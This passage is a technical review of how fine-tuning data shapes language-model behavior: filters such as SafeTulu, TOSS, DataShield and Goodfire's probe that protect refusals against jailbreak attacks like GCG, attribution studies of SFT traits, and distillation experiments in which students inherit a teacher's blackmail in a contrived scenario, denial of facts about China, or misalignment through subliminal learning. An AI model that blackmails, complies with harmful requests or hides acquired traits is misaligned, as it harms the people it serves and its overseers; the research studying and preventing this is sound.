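Li and colleagues compared LARF with random removal when they tested it on task data. After training on code, three models had attack success rates 4 to 6 percentage points lower with LARF than with random removal. After training on medical questions or mathematics, the two Llama models' rates were less than 1 point lower with LARF. In one of these cases, training had not weakened refusals even with random removal. Llama 3.1 complied with 11.0% of harmful requests after medical training, compared with 13.3% before it.

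The most careful comparison dates from October 2026. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, filtered Tulu 3, a fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so storing one for every example would be impractical. Instead, they compressed each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 grid and approximated the grid by the product of two vectors, u and v. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of training example a to unsafe answer b is then

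s(a, b) = Σ (u_a · u_b)(v_a · v_b)

summed over the layers. They used only the last four blocks of a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and processed the whole data set in about an hour on eight GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues then deleted the 20% of examples most similar to a collection of 43,469 unsafe answers, and named the remaining data SafeTulu. For comparison, they deleted 20% at random, by a language model's safety ratings, or by He and colleagues' gradient score. They tested the resulting models with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Each attack success rate is an average over three training runs:

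| Model | Unfiltered | Random deletion | Safety ratings | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen, whose rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu's advantage over random deletion ranged from 15 points for Qwen to 2.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had much less room to improve. Against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, the advantage was about 3 to 6 points. SafeTulu models refused harmless prompts about as often as models trained on all the data, so they had not become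 safer simply by refusing more prompts of every kind.

The two rival filters were at most 6 points better than random deletion, and the score from He and colleagues was slightly worse than random deletion for Olmo. Reddy and colleagues did not test SEAL, LARF, DataShield or TOSS. They also give no attack success rates from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the safety loss their filter prevented.

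Surprisingly, the filter removed about 40% of two large groups of safety examples in Tulu 3, twice the overall rate, including plain refusals of harmful requests. A likely reason is that the method measures similarity to unsafe answers without subtracting similarity to safe ones, so it may match examples by the subject of the request as well as by the response. Despite these deletions, the models became harder to attack.

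Among the ordinary examples, the filter tended to delete failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct, immediate answers may teach models to comply, but they stress that these patterns don't establish a cause.

The evidence for TOSS is harder to compare, because the training data in its main tests combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 openly harmful ones. Li and colleagues also mostly report win rates, the share of replies that GPT-4o preferred to those of a model trained on the unfiltered data. On harmful requests, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 87.5% with TOSS, 68.8% with SEAL and 65.0% when they deleted tokens at random. When the training data contained no openly harmful examples, TOSS and SEAL had almost equal win rates, 55.8% and 55.6%.

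A model can also have a high win rate and still comply with many harmful requests. In one TOSS experiment, the filtered model won 90.8% of the comparisons but complied with 53.0% of the harmful requests. It won so often because the unfiltered model complied with 87.6%.

### How much to delete

DataShield and SafeTulu both delete 20% of the examples, and TOSS deletes 10% of the tokens. These shares are largely conventions. Reddy and colleagues checked theirs by training Llama 3.2 1B with different amounts of data removed:

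| Share deleted | Attack success, gradient filter | Attack success, safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

The two filters performed about equally well when they removed less than 20% of the examples, but at 20% the gradient filter did clearly better. At 40%, both models were less safe than the one trained on all the examples, possibly because both filters were by then removing examples that help the model refuse. The best share to remove probably depends on the data set, and a developer can find it only by training and testing several models, which multiplies the cost.

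After filtering out 20% of Dolly, Llama 3 trained on the remaining data still complied with 60% of harmful requests. When trained on only the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield ranked safest, it complied with 2%, well below its rate before fine-tuning. The risky material therefore seems to make up much more than a fifth of Dolly.

However, keeping only the safest examples would change what the model learns. DataShield's low-risk examples were mostly classification, fact extraction and questions about a supplied passage, with short answers. Its high-risk examples were more often brainstorming and open questions with long answers, and a developer of a general assistant would want to keep such examples.

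### Other models and longer training

The same data can affect similar models very differently. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the attack success rate by 51 points for Llama 3.1 but only 11 for Llama 3, although the two models are the same size and started at similar rates.

In a preliminary study for DataRx, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a tenfold higher learning rate weakened refusals further in most cases. The higher rate also tended to improve accuracy on the task, so users have a reason to choose it. Mistral 7B, which already complied with 65.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

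Such differences make it risky to compare results across papers. After training on 1,000 random Dolly examples, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate on DirectHarm4 of 54.0% in the LARF paper and 21.5% in the DataShield paper. That gap is much larger than any difference between LARF and DataShield in the filtering experiment.

There is better evidence that a selection made with one model works for others. The strongest case is SafeTulu, where deleting examples selected with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model helped Llama and Olmo models, including one with 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues found that examples selected as damaging to one model also damage others. The 100 Alpaca examples they chose with Llama 2 7B gave Llama 3 8B an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

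TOSS has a narrower range because it scores individual tokens, and Li and colleagues tested transfer only between models that divide text into the same tokens. Its results also depend on the harmful reference model. When they trained that model on 500 harmful examples instead of 1,300, the win rate of a Llama 2 model on harmful requests fell from 69% to 44%, which is worse than using no filter. Two rounds of retraining the reference model on examples it had flagged raised the win rate to 74%.

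Much less is known about longer training. DataShield's models made three passes through the filtered data and TOSS's made two, and neither team trained them for longer. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through unfiltered Alpaca data did not necessarily increase harmful answers, possibly because overfitting also made the models worse at giving them. The examples left after filtering keep changing the model as training continues, and if many of them push it slightly toward compliance, a longer run could eventually cause much of the damage that the filter prevented.

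### Why refusal may be easier to protect

One hypothesis is that refusal is unusually easy to protect by selecting data, because the model already refuses harmful requests and its choice to refuse or comply depends largely on the first few words of its response. The filter would then only have to remove examples that disturb this choice.

Several findings fit this idea. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on ordinary data and found that its representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The main change was a shift along the compliance direction. If most of the damage lies along one direction, a score that measures movement in that direction should find many of the examples responsible. In their work on TOSS, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the model toward unsafe behavior most strongly in the first few tokens, where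 an agreeable opening replaced a refusal. This could also explain why lists are so damaging, since an answer that begins with "1." has already passed the point where the model would normally refuse.

Reddy and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, testing whether gradients could distinguish insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned, from similar secure code. They measured how often an insecure example scored higher than a secure one, where chance is 50%. In models that had already become misaligned, the figure was 86.5% for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen. In the original models, which are all a developer has before fine-tuning, it was 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. A small, ordinary model was enough to choose SafeTulu's deletions, but here gradients distinguished the two kinds of code poorly or not at all until the model was already misaligned. Rosser and Lee's filters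 likewise failed for most of the broad behaviors they tried.

Other results suggest that an answer's opening words are only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues found that some later tokens also moved the model toward unsafe behavior. When they stopped the model from learning the first five tokens of every answer, it became safer but worse at its task. SafeTulu's filter, which uses gradients from the whole example, outperformed He and colleagues' score, which uses only the first ten tokens of the answer. However, the two methods also differ in other ways.

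Even if the hypothesis is right, examples that weaken refusals could be both easy to find and common. Almost any helpful answer teaches some compliance, which may be why Llama 3 remained so unsafe after fine-tuning on Dolly without the riskiest fifth of the data.

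## Removing the apparent source of a broad trait

Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors from Olmo 3 by deleting the fine-tuning examples that seemed responsible for them. For most of the behaviors, this worked no better than deleting examples at random, but refusal was an exception. Refusing a request is a narrower behavior than a political lean or a habit of comforting users, which can show in answers on many subjects.

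### Seven behaviors and 25,000 examples

The experiment started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after midtraining. Repeating the full SFT stage for every test would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee used a smaller version of it. They sampled about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning version, keeping the original mix of categories but leaving out very long examples. They then trained rank-64 LoRA adapters. The rank limits how complicated a change the adapters can make to each of the model's matrices.

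To find behaviors that appeared after SFT, they questioned the models directly and used SURF, an automated search tool that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chunky Post-Training*. They chose using bold type heavily, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

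Four kinds of data attribution then scored every training example for each behavior:

- For the probe, a larger Olmo model wrote answers that showed the behavior strongly and answers that showed its opposite. A linear classifier learned to tell the two apart from the model's internal activations. The score of example x is ŵ · (h(x) − μ), where h(x) is its average activation, μ is the average over all the examples, and ŵ is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1.
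- For the language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.
- The activation method measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on each example, and compared that with the shift on prompts that bring out the behavior.
- The gradient method, EK-FAC, approximated the influence function.

Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrained from the midtrained model, then did the same with the top 25%. They compared each result with a baseline of removing examples at random.

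### Feelings that stayed valid

Apart from refusal, removing the top 10% did not reduce the behaviors more than random removal did, and removing 25% helped little. The one apparent success, with ethical frameworks, came from the training run that had largely failed to produce an assistant.

The clearest case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and only 1.2% contained "feeling" at all. The filter deleted 2,500 examples (10%), several times as many as both groups combined, but the model still comforted users in the same words as often as before.

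For the behavior of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee removed more and more data in the order the judge had ranked it. The behavior declined, but no faster than when they removed data at random. Bold type is easy to find because a pair of asterisks marks it, so they also tried stripping the asterisks from the training examples. The share of the model's answers that used bold type did not fall.

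### Training on code alone

If a small group of examples taught these behaviors, a model not trained on those examples should lack them. Rosser and Lee tested this by fine-tuning the midtrained model on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. The resulting models still leaned liberal and still presented both sides. They also used bold type and validated feelings, though to a lesser extent. Refusals did not increase.

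They then added back the quarter of the examples that the probe or the judge had linked most closely to refusal. Refusal returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%. For refusal, then, there is evidence both that deleting the examples weakens the behavior and that adding them restores it.

The coding result had a precedent. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on a single narrow task and compared their answers to general requests with those of a normally instruction-tuned model. A model as good as the instruction-tuned one would win half the comparisons.

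| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, share won | First OLMo 7B, share won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write Python could produce a biography or a recipe on request, though not very well. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result from Llama 2 without fine-tuning by combining it with three handwritten rules: end the answer sooner, avoid repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words. That version won 24.4% of its comparisons. The rules contain no information about biographies or recipes, so the model must have learned to write them in pretraining.

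### When the source is narrow

Poor attribution tools could also explain the failures. To check, Rosser and Lee tested the tools on their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, where they knew which examples caused the emergent misalignment. Each method deleted 6,000 of the 12,000 examples. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of risky advice among the remaining examples.

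| Removal method | Misaligned replies | Bad examples deleted | Bad advice in the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72% | 0 | 50% |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 | 50% |
| EK-FAC | 12.15% | 4,249 | 29% |
| Activation | 6.14% | 4,058 | 32% |
| Probe | 2.65% | 4,583 | 24% |
| Language-model judge | 0.00% | 5,837 | 3% |
| Perfect filter | 0.00% | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge's instructions differed from those in the main experiment only in the description of the behavior. Filtering with the judge removed the misalignment completely, and filtering with the probe nearly did. The probe's 2.65% warrants some caution because the probe left 1,417 bad examples in place, and Dubiński and colleagues found that diluted bad data can still cause misbehavior on prompts that resemble it.

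The number of bad examples deleted does not fully explain the results. EK-FAC deleted more of them than the activation method did, but its model was twice as misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with 12 training runs for each filter. Without filtering, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Randomly deleting a fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

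Removing the worst 1,180 examples reduced misalignment by only five points because the data was redundant. Training on a random 5% of it, fewer than 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. In Rosser and Lee's test, the 163 bad examples that the judge's filter missed caused no measurable harm, but they were mixed with 5,837 ordinary conversations. Filtering seems to work much better when most of the remaining examples teach something other than the unwanted behavior.

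Murray and colleagues give an example from a real SFT set. Tulu 3, an earlier model from Ai2, denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to about 250 of roughly 940,000 examples, in which the model corrects questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Removing those examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions with true premises. But the 250 examples were not the only source. They belonged to a collection of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole collection lowered the background rate of denials further.

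### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the traits that survived. SFT may teach them through faint signals spread across nearly all the examples. Alternatively, the midtrained model may already have learned them as part of an assistant character, and SFT may only elicit them by making the model act as an assistant more consistently.

Filtering would fail under either explanation. Suppose all 25,000 examples contribute equally to a trait. Deleting any 2,500 then removes a tenth of the cause, so even the best possible ranking does no better than random selection. If the 2,500 chosen examples each contribute twice the average, deleting them still removes only a fifth. If SFT only elicits the trait, the developer would have to delete so much data that training would no longer produce an assistant.

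Influence scores have a further problem here because they estimate the effect of slightly changing one example's weight. When thousands of other examples would have the same effect, that estimate is close to zero for all of them, and the ranking may be mostly noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also identifies redundancy as a cause of poor attribution. Researchers at Google DeepMind conclude that attribution suits behaviors that depend on a few examples, not those that any large enough subset would produce. They had more success replacing answers than deleting them.

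To tell the two explanations apart, Rosser and Lee looked for the traits in the midtrained model before any SFT. A direct comparison with their fine-tuned model is unfair because the midtrained model often strays from the question, giving a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned one. So they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening for it, and separately counted only the usable answers. These checks narrowed the gap between the two models, and closed it entirely for some behaviors. A clear gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviors that were weaker after training on code.

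In a further test, Rosser and Lee took answers from Ai2's own fully fine-tuned model, cut each one off just before the behavior appeared, and had the midtrained model continue it. For most behaviors, the midtrained model continued much as the fine-tuned one had. Only refusal and validating feelings still seemed to have been learned from SFT.

| Behavior | Filter beat random removal | After training on code alone | Gap left after the "Okay" and usable-answer checks | Likely origin |
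|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No increase | Yes | Taught in SFT |
| Validating feelings | No | Present, but weaker | Yes | Taught in SFT |
| Bold type | No | Present, but weaker | Yes | Unclear |
| The other four | No | Present | Little or none | Elicited by SFT |

The model apparently learned to validate feelings during SFT, but deleting the examples most likely to have taught this did not remove the behavior. Filtering therefore does not always remove a behavior learned in SFT. Perhaps the model learns a sympathetic manner from many examples and produces the familiar phrase on its own. This is less likely with refusal, because examples such as coding answers contain nothing like a refusal.

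Midtraining could be a second source of the behaviors, since its data already includes Tulu 3 examples, some of which reappear in the SFT set. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint that had gone through pretraining but not midtraining. This checkpoint gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay," did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as in the original experiment, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors.

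Filtering worked somewhat better from this starting point, particularly for validating feelings when Rosser and Lee removed 10% of the data. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full model's behavior than it had after midtraining. Both results suggest that midtraining supplies part of the assistant character, and so part of the behavior that filtering could not remove. They don't show that midtraining supplies all of it, because most of the behaviors still appeared without midtraining and filtering still had less effect than Rosser and Lee had expected. Some of the improvement may also not be real, since the models that scored lower on a behavior were often worse assistants too.

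### Limits and a partial replication

The fine-tuned model in these experiments was only partly trained as an assistant. It gave usable answers half as often as Ai2's own version, which was trained on the full data and gave them 98% of the time. Anything that makes such a model behave slightly more or less like an assistant will change its scores on several behaviors at once, which makes the effect of a particular filter hard to see. Training on a hundred times as much data and updating all of the parameters might also tie some traits more closely to particular examples.

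According to Rosser and Lee's own tests, several of their target behaviors were generic chatbot habits that the model had before SFT, so there was little reason to expect an SFT filter to remove them. Only two behaviors clearly came from SFT, and filtering worked for one of them, which is weak evidence for a general rule about behaviors that SFT teaches.

The measurements could also have missed small effects. With 100 questions per behavior, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the behavior appears in about half the answers, so a filter that beat random removal by 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The judge's instructions may not have suited every behavior either. The judge had to ignore the subject of an example and look for signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical agreement, which have little obvious connection with the use of bold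 type.

A commenter has challenged the result on bold type after having Claude attempt a quick replication. The commenter reported that removing bold type from the right part of the data reduced it in the model's answers, and believed that the original test had edited only the coding examples, although Rosser and Lee describe removing the asterisks from the training data in general. The replication also found bold type in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original, possibly because the questions differed. The commenter warned that these checks could be wrong in subtle ways. If they are right, filtering can reduce bold type more than the study suggests, but SFT is also less responsible for it, because the midtrained model already used bold type in most of its answers.

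### Goodfire's preference data

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, had much more success with a filter on OLMo 2. The filter targeted the behavior described earlier, in which DPO makes the model comply with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. When asked to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, the model complied 0% of the time before DPO and 95% of the time after.

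Goodfire's researchers compared the change they wanted to prevent with the change that each pair of accepted and rejected answers teaches:

v = average of [ h(answer after DPO) − h(answer before DPO) ]

score = cos( v, h(accepted answer) − h(rejected answer) )

Here h is an answer's average activation in the model before DPO. The first average covers 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterward. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the rejected answer refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied, so the data trained the model both to comply with and to refuse similar requests.

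The researchers changed the set of 378,000 pairs in three ways and repeated the whole DPO stage each time. They tested the resulting models on 120 real user prompts with formatting instructions, taking 100 answers to each:

| Change to the data | Relative fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap accepted and rejected | 78% |
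| Delete pairs with answers from four particular models | 84% |

The first change removed 8% of the data and left scores for mathematics and instruction-following about the same, though refusals of harmless requests rose slightly. Swapping the labels had a larger effect, probably because pairs that had taught bad behavior then taught good behavior, but it slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics. The third change deleted every pair that included an answer from any of four of the 20 language models that had written the answers. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, so it is much less targeted than the first change.

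At 30,000 deletions, the probe outperformed a language-model judge and a gradient method, but both did better than the probe for the smallest deletion. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full data set, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method.

Goodfire's success is more likely due to its target than to a better method. Goodfire was trying to change when a model refuses, and refusal was also the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter. A better method can't fully explain the success, because Rosser and Lee's activation scores were variants of the same approach, and they worked on the financial advice but failed on the broad traits. Sun and colleagues used activation differences in the preference data to predict how Olmo 3's values would change during DPO. They found that most of the change was a lower tendency to refuse, and concluded that their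 method was probably detecting refusal rather than values.

However, Rosser and Lee weakened refusal by deleting examples of it, while Goodfire preserved refusal by deleting examples that rewarded compliance. A developer who wants a safer model usually needs a filter like Goodfire's.

Goodfire's researchers also knew the behavior was new because the model refused these requests immediately before DPO. The cause therefore had to lie in the DPO data or in how the model learned from it, and there was no earlier source for a filter to miss. Preference data also helps because subtracting one answer from another to the same prompt cancels much of what they share, such as the subject. An SFT example has only one answer, so a score meant to measure behavior can more easily reflect the subject instead.

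Goodfire's later *Predictive Data Debugging* supports the view that the target matters. It examines about 260,000 pairs of preference data for newer Olmo models and forecasts what DPO will teach before any training begins. The company could then prevent the loss of refusals. The models also learned to invent web links in answers on sensitive topics and to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced these two side effects, even though the researchers had found the examples responsible.

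In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind that work, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also deliberately trained traits into a Llama model, making it, for instance, more cheerful, more formal or prone to mentioning goblins. They did this by rewriting the SFT answers to 5% of the prompts and adding preference pairs for another 5%. They then tried four ways of suppressing each trait during DPO. For broad, diffuse traits, filtering out the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than changing the prompt, the activations or the reward. Cheerfulness can affect almost every sentence of an answer, so the model can probably still learn it after its most obvious signs are deleted.

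## Deleting a teacher model's answers compared with replacing them

Developers often fine-tune a language model, called the student, on answers written by another model, called the teacher. A strong teacher can produce thousands of worked solutions far more cheaply than people can, and the student acquires some of its skill, a process known as distillation. Olmo 3, for instance, was trained on answers from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

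The student can also pick up the teacher's habits. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to predict every token of an answer, including the teacher's phrasing, reasoning and reaction to odd requests as well as the solution. Deleting the answers that openly show a bad habit still leaves thousands of others from the same teacher.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggests how much these answers can matter. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data and compared them with the released models. The scores were very similar on tests of cheating at programming tasks, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and decisions in dilemmas, so reinforcement learning and other later stages seemed to change little. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.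 A commenter offered a different explanation, that Gemini's later safety training may be weak.

### Four sets of answers to the same prompts

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out what in the SFT data gave Gemini 3 Flash three of its traits: blackmail in a contrived scenario, doubt that the year is 2026, and distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and paired them with four sets of answers, Olmo's original set and one each written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. The prompts and the starting model were the same each time, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the answers.

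The student kept both the blackmail and the date confusion when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but neither when trained on Olmo's original answers. The results with Kimi's and GLM's answers fitted the same pattern, in that teachers that scored higher on a trait tended to produce students that scored higher on it too. Student and teacher scores matched only loosely, with students showing less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

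A model may also not blackmail anyone because it never notices the opportunity. This probably explains why Olmo 3 itself didn't, since its reasoning almost never mentioned the possibility. It doesn't fully explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash, because the student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to use it after noticing it.

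Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. The pretrained model also seemed to matter, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data.

The researchers also mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share of the answers. Blackmail rose faster, and a fairly small share of Gemini answers was enough to produce it, though those results were noisier.

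### Replacing the answers to 540 prompts

Google DeepMind's researchers then changed only the answers to particular kinds of prompt. In 540 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved playing a role. When the researchers used Olmo's answers to those 540 prompts and Gemini's to the other 9,460, the student did not blackmail. It did blackmail when they used Gemini's answers to the 540 and Olmo's to the rest. But when they deleted the 540 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, how often the student blackmailed hardly changed.

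The result was the same for date confusion. Replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the trait, while deleting those answers had almost no effect.

A linear model with two parameters can produce this pattern. Let *a* be a general tendency to behave like Gemini and *b* an adjustment that applies only in role-play, so the tendency is *a* on ordinary prompts and *a* + *b* in role-play. Both parameters start at zero, and gradient descent fits them to the training examples, with Gemini's answers labeled 1 and Olmo's labeled 0.

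| Ordinary answers | Role-play answers | a | b | Tendency in role-play | Blackmail in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Gemini | Deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini | Olmo | 1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Olmo | Olmo | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Olmo | Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Gemini | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

After deletion, no remaining example changes *b*, so the model treats role-play like everything else. Replacement adds examples that conflict with the general tendency. Lowering the weight of Gemini's role-play answers would have no effect in this model, because learning the ordinary answers is already enough to fit the role-play ones. Google DeepMind did not test lower weights, but on this account there is little reason to expect them to work better than deletion.

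In the third row, the general tendency *a* is still 1, and Olmo's answers cancel it only in role-play. A developer who measured only blackmail could conclude that replacement had removed the source of the problem when it had only taught the model an exception. Google DeepMind used one test for each trait, so its results can't rule out such an exception.

Role-play prompts affected blackmail, but so did almost every other subset the researchers tried. For example, blackmail increased when they used Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, from a safety data set called WildGuardMix. Gemini or Olmo had refused each of these prompts. Only the prompts with dates affected date confusion more than expected, so the claim that a particular set of answers causes the trait is stronger for date confusion than for blackmail.

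### A replication with open models

An independent researcher repeated parts of the work in July 2026 with publicly available models. The researcher used 20,000 prompts, again from Olmo 3's SFT distribution, and paired each student with a teacher from a different model family.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the scenario. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been post-trained and rarely blackmailed. For false claims about China, the teacher was Qwen3.5 9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student was a small pretrained Llama model.

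| Student's behavior | Blackmail | Documented facts about China denied |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| After training on the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| After deleting the suspect examples | 26.2% | about 35% |
| After training with another model's answers to targeted prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

The blackmail experiment closely matches Google DeepMind's. The researcher identified 844 role-play prompts, 4.2% of the total. Deleting them made no difference, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with Qwen3.5 9B's removed about four fifths of the increase caused by training. The 25.8% figure combines three training runs, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%.

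In the China experiment, a classifier found only 4 sensitive examples among the 20,000, so there was almost nothing to delete. The student had apparently learned to deny facts about China from answers on other subjects. The researcher then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. A student trained with honest answers to these prompts from Gemma 3 27B denied about 5% of the facts, compared with about 48% for one trained with Qwen's answers.

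This second remedy added data rather than replacing it, because the original data contained almost no prompts on the subject. Its effect is also less surprising, because honest answers about China directly teach the behavior being tested, whereas an ordinary role-play answer has no obvious connection with blackmailing an executive. The researcher compared such fixes to whack-a-mole because they deal with one subject at a time.

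In the negative emotion experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was a pretrained Qwen model. After a language-model judge removed all 1,011 answers with even a trace of distress, the student still scored 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 10. Deleting every answer that any of several judges flagged removed 1,988 answers and gave a score of 0.63. The difference between the two scores was within the variation between training runs. Both students showed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers, although their worst outbursts were milder than Gemma's. This experiment did not include replacing answers.

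The replication was only partial. When the researcher trained the pretrained Qwen model on Gemma 4's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, even though it engaged with the scenario. The small Llama model blackmailed in at most 3.3%, probably because it could not follow the scenario well enough. So a teacher's traits do not pass to every student. The replication could not test date confusion because none of the candidate teachers showed it. Three newer Gemini Flash models didn't show it either, which suggests that the test may have been too weak.

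The results also differed for negative emotion, where the teacher mattered in the replication but hardly mattered in Google DeepMind's experiment. The two experiments used different students and different teachers, and neither result shows which difference was responsible.

### Subliminal learning

One possible reason deletion fails is that the trait does not depend on what the answers are about. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that were numbers in a strict format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. When asked about its favorite animal, the student chose owls much more often than before.

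The same thing happened with other animals and trees, and with code and mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning also gave misaligned answers, although the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of misalignment. Neither language models nor the researchers could reliably find the hidden trait in the data.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher if both started from the same parameters. For squared loss, the core of the argument is short. Suppose both start at θ₀ and a little training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + d. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. One training step with learning rate η changes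 the student's parameters by

η JᵀJ d

and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

d · (η JᵀJ d) = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The argument holds whatever the input is about. But if the student starts from different parameters, the gap between the two outputs is no longer Jd, and the argument fails.

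This kind of transfer can weaken refusals. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusal in two teachers by altering their internal activations, and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They measured transfer as

τ = (student's attack success rate − control student's) / (altered teacher's rate − normal teacher's)

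where the control student learned from the normal teacher. With the strongest alteration, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so τ was 0.61. For Llama 2 it was 0.32. Milder damage to the Llama teacher hardly passed on at all: when the teacher complied with 45% of the requests, its student complied with 5%. Each rate comes from 100 requests, and every student started from the same model as its teacher.

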